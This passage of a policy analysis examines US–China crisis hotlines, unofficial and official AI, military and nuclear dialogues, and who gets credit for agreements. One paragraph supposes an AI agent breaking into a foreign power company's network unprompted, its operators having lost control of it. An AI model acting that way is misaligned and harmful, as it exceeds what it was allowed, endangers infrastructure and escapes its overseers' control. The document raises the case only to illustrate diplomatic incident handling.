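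The hotlines between China and the United States work technically, but Chinese officers generally can't speak for their government in a crisis until political leaders have decided what to say. The Chinese government also grants contact when relations are good and withdraws it when angry, while American officials value contact most when relations are bad. Some Chinese analysts add that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast, because American commanders would expect to be able to explain any accident.

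The system worked in 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon official told Founders Pledge that the Chinese passed on this fear through unofficial and semi-official dialogues. It reached American defence leaders, who used the telephone link to say that no attack was coming. General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were ever going to attack.

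Part of this account depends on one anonymous official, but it would explain why a hotline might work when China wants reassurance, as it did in 2020, and fail when China wants to show displeasure, as it did in 2023. The 2020 case is in one respect better evidence for dialogues than the 1972 treaty, because the message can be traced from the meetings to the phone call.

An AI incident could make China more willing to talk or less. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network without anyone having told it to. A quick call might persuade Beijing that the break-in wasn't an attack, so Beijing would have good reason to answer. If a Chinese agent did the same in the United States, Chinese officials might prefer to say nothing, because to explain the incident they would have to admit that they had lost control of the agent and perhaps reveal what it could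 do.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. They work for the Institute for Security and Technology, which has received a grant to plan US–China dialogues, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But experience with the hotlines supports their argument. Operators test the Washington–Moscow link every hour, and an AI channel would need similar practice, along with staff who are allowed to reply.

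### Military and nuclear talks

Military talks between the United States and China have depended mostly on Taiwan. China cancelled several in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023, at the same meeting where they agreed to talk about AI. In September 2024, the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific spoke by video with the Chinese general responsible for the South China Sea, the kind of contact that might prevent a collision from turning into a battle.

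Unofficial nuclear talks partly filled the gap left by official ones. At the Pacific Forum's dialogue, Chinese delegates offered reassurances that China wouldn't make nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to a Reuters report quoted by Founders Pledge. American officials can't take this at face value, but China publishes so little about its nuclear plans that even an unreliable statement may be useful when combined with other evidence.

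The Pacific Forum's newer dialogue adds Russia and covers nuclear command and control and the danger of escalation. Founders Pledge announced a 2025 grant for it, and no results are public yet. Inter Mediate's grant the same year was partly for talks between China and India, which almost nobody else in this field appears to fund.

There are also general political exchanges. On November 12, 2026, representatives of American political parties and businesses met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) consists almost entirely of calls for stability and more dialogue. Such meetings may build relationships, but they can be just as vague as talks about AI.

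| Channel | Public result | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial AI dialogues, since 2019 | Shared definitions and joint statements | None known |
| Official AI talks in Geneva, 2024 | No joint statement | No second round under Biden |
| Biden and Xi on AI and nuclear weapons, 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not a continuing channel |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed in September; no public sign that either is operating | None known |
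| Military talks | Senior commanders spoke in 2024; faster work on crisis communications promised in 2026 | China cancelled several in 2022 over Taiwan |
| Official nuclear arms control talks | One round in 2023 | China suspended them in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan |
| Pacific Forum's US–China nuclear dialogue | Chinese reassurances about Taiwan | No meeting in person for five years |
| Pacific Forum's US–China–Russia dialogue | None yet | None known |

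### What AI added

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their summits in 2026, and in September their governments agreed to set up a channel for it. Focusing on AI also helped organisers adapt to a new administration. Founders Pledge wanted the Institute for Security and Technology to plan talks on AGI and superintelligence that would "resonate" with Trump's officials, who might have been less receptive to a proposal about arms control.

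It is less clear that this attention helped other subjects. In both November 2023 and September 2026, the two governments made progress on AI and on military communications at the same summit. Perhaps AI made the meetings more productive, but a general improvement in relations would explain both results equally well. Taiwan remained on the agenda in Shenzhen, where Xi pressed Trump on it and Trump said that the United States didn't support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua.

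The two countries' shared interest seems real but narrow. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought they could cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management because both are vulnerable, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology. Both governments can accept a warning system or a sentence about human control without giving up any advantage. They haven't agreed to slow AI development or allow inspections of it. When Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions, he said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

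AI also brought in computer scientists who would otherwise have had little reason to take part in diplomacy. Some of them know more than any diplomat about what a model might do, and that knowledge could matter as much for an incident channel as seismology did for the test ban. They don't replace people who understand the Chinese military or Russian nuclear doctrine.

None of these cases shows that the AI talks put a Russia or India specialist out of work or prevented a crisis dialogue. But the official AI channel includes neither Russia nor India, so it can't replace work on those countries even if it succeeds. The US–China–Russia nuclear talks and the funding for China–India contacts suggest that AI has not completely displaced other subjects so far.

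The fear that technology rivalry would disrupt talks has only partly come true. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought this would test the détente, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute remained unresolved. The leaders still met and discussed AI. Disputes over Taiwan, by contrast, have shut down military and nuclear talks. Because the same officials handle AI and trade, a serious dispute over chips or tariffs could still shut down the AI channel too.

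### Credit for agreements

Founders Pledge gives an example of what unofficial diplomacy might do. Official talks make progress, a new president has no interest in them, and the experts keep meeting until another government is ready. The AI talks followed a similar course. After Geneva, the official talks lapsed for two years while unofficial ones continued, and then Trump unexpectedly revived the official talks.

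The experts may have kept the idea alive, and Founders Pledge did pay for briefings to Trump's officials on what the US–China AI dialogues had found. Or the models may have become so capable that both governments would have wanted a warning system anyway. The outcome would look much the same in either case. Comparing countries that hold dialogues with countries that don't wouldn't show which explanation is right, because governments tend to permit talks when they already want an agreement.

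Confidentiality makes the problem worse. Participants speak freely because nobody will quote them, officials rarely say where they got an idea, and organisers who need funding have a reason to claim credit. Organisers could keep a sealed, dated record of each proposal and the officials they briefed, and open it years later. Researchers could then at least check whether an idea reached a government before it was adopted.
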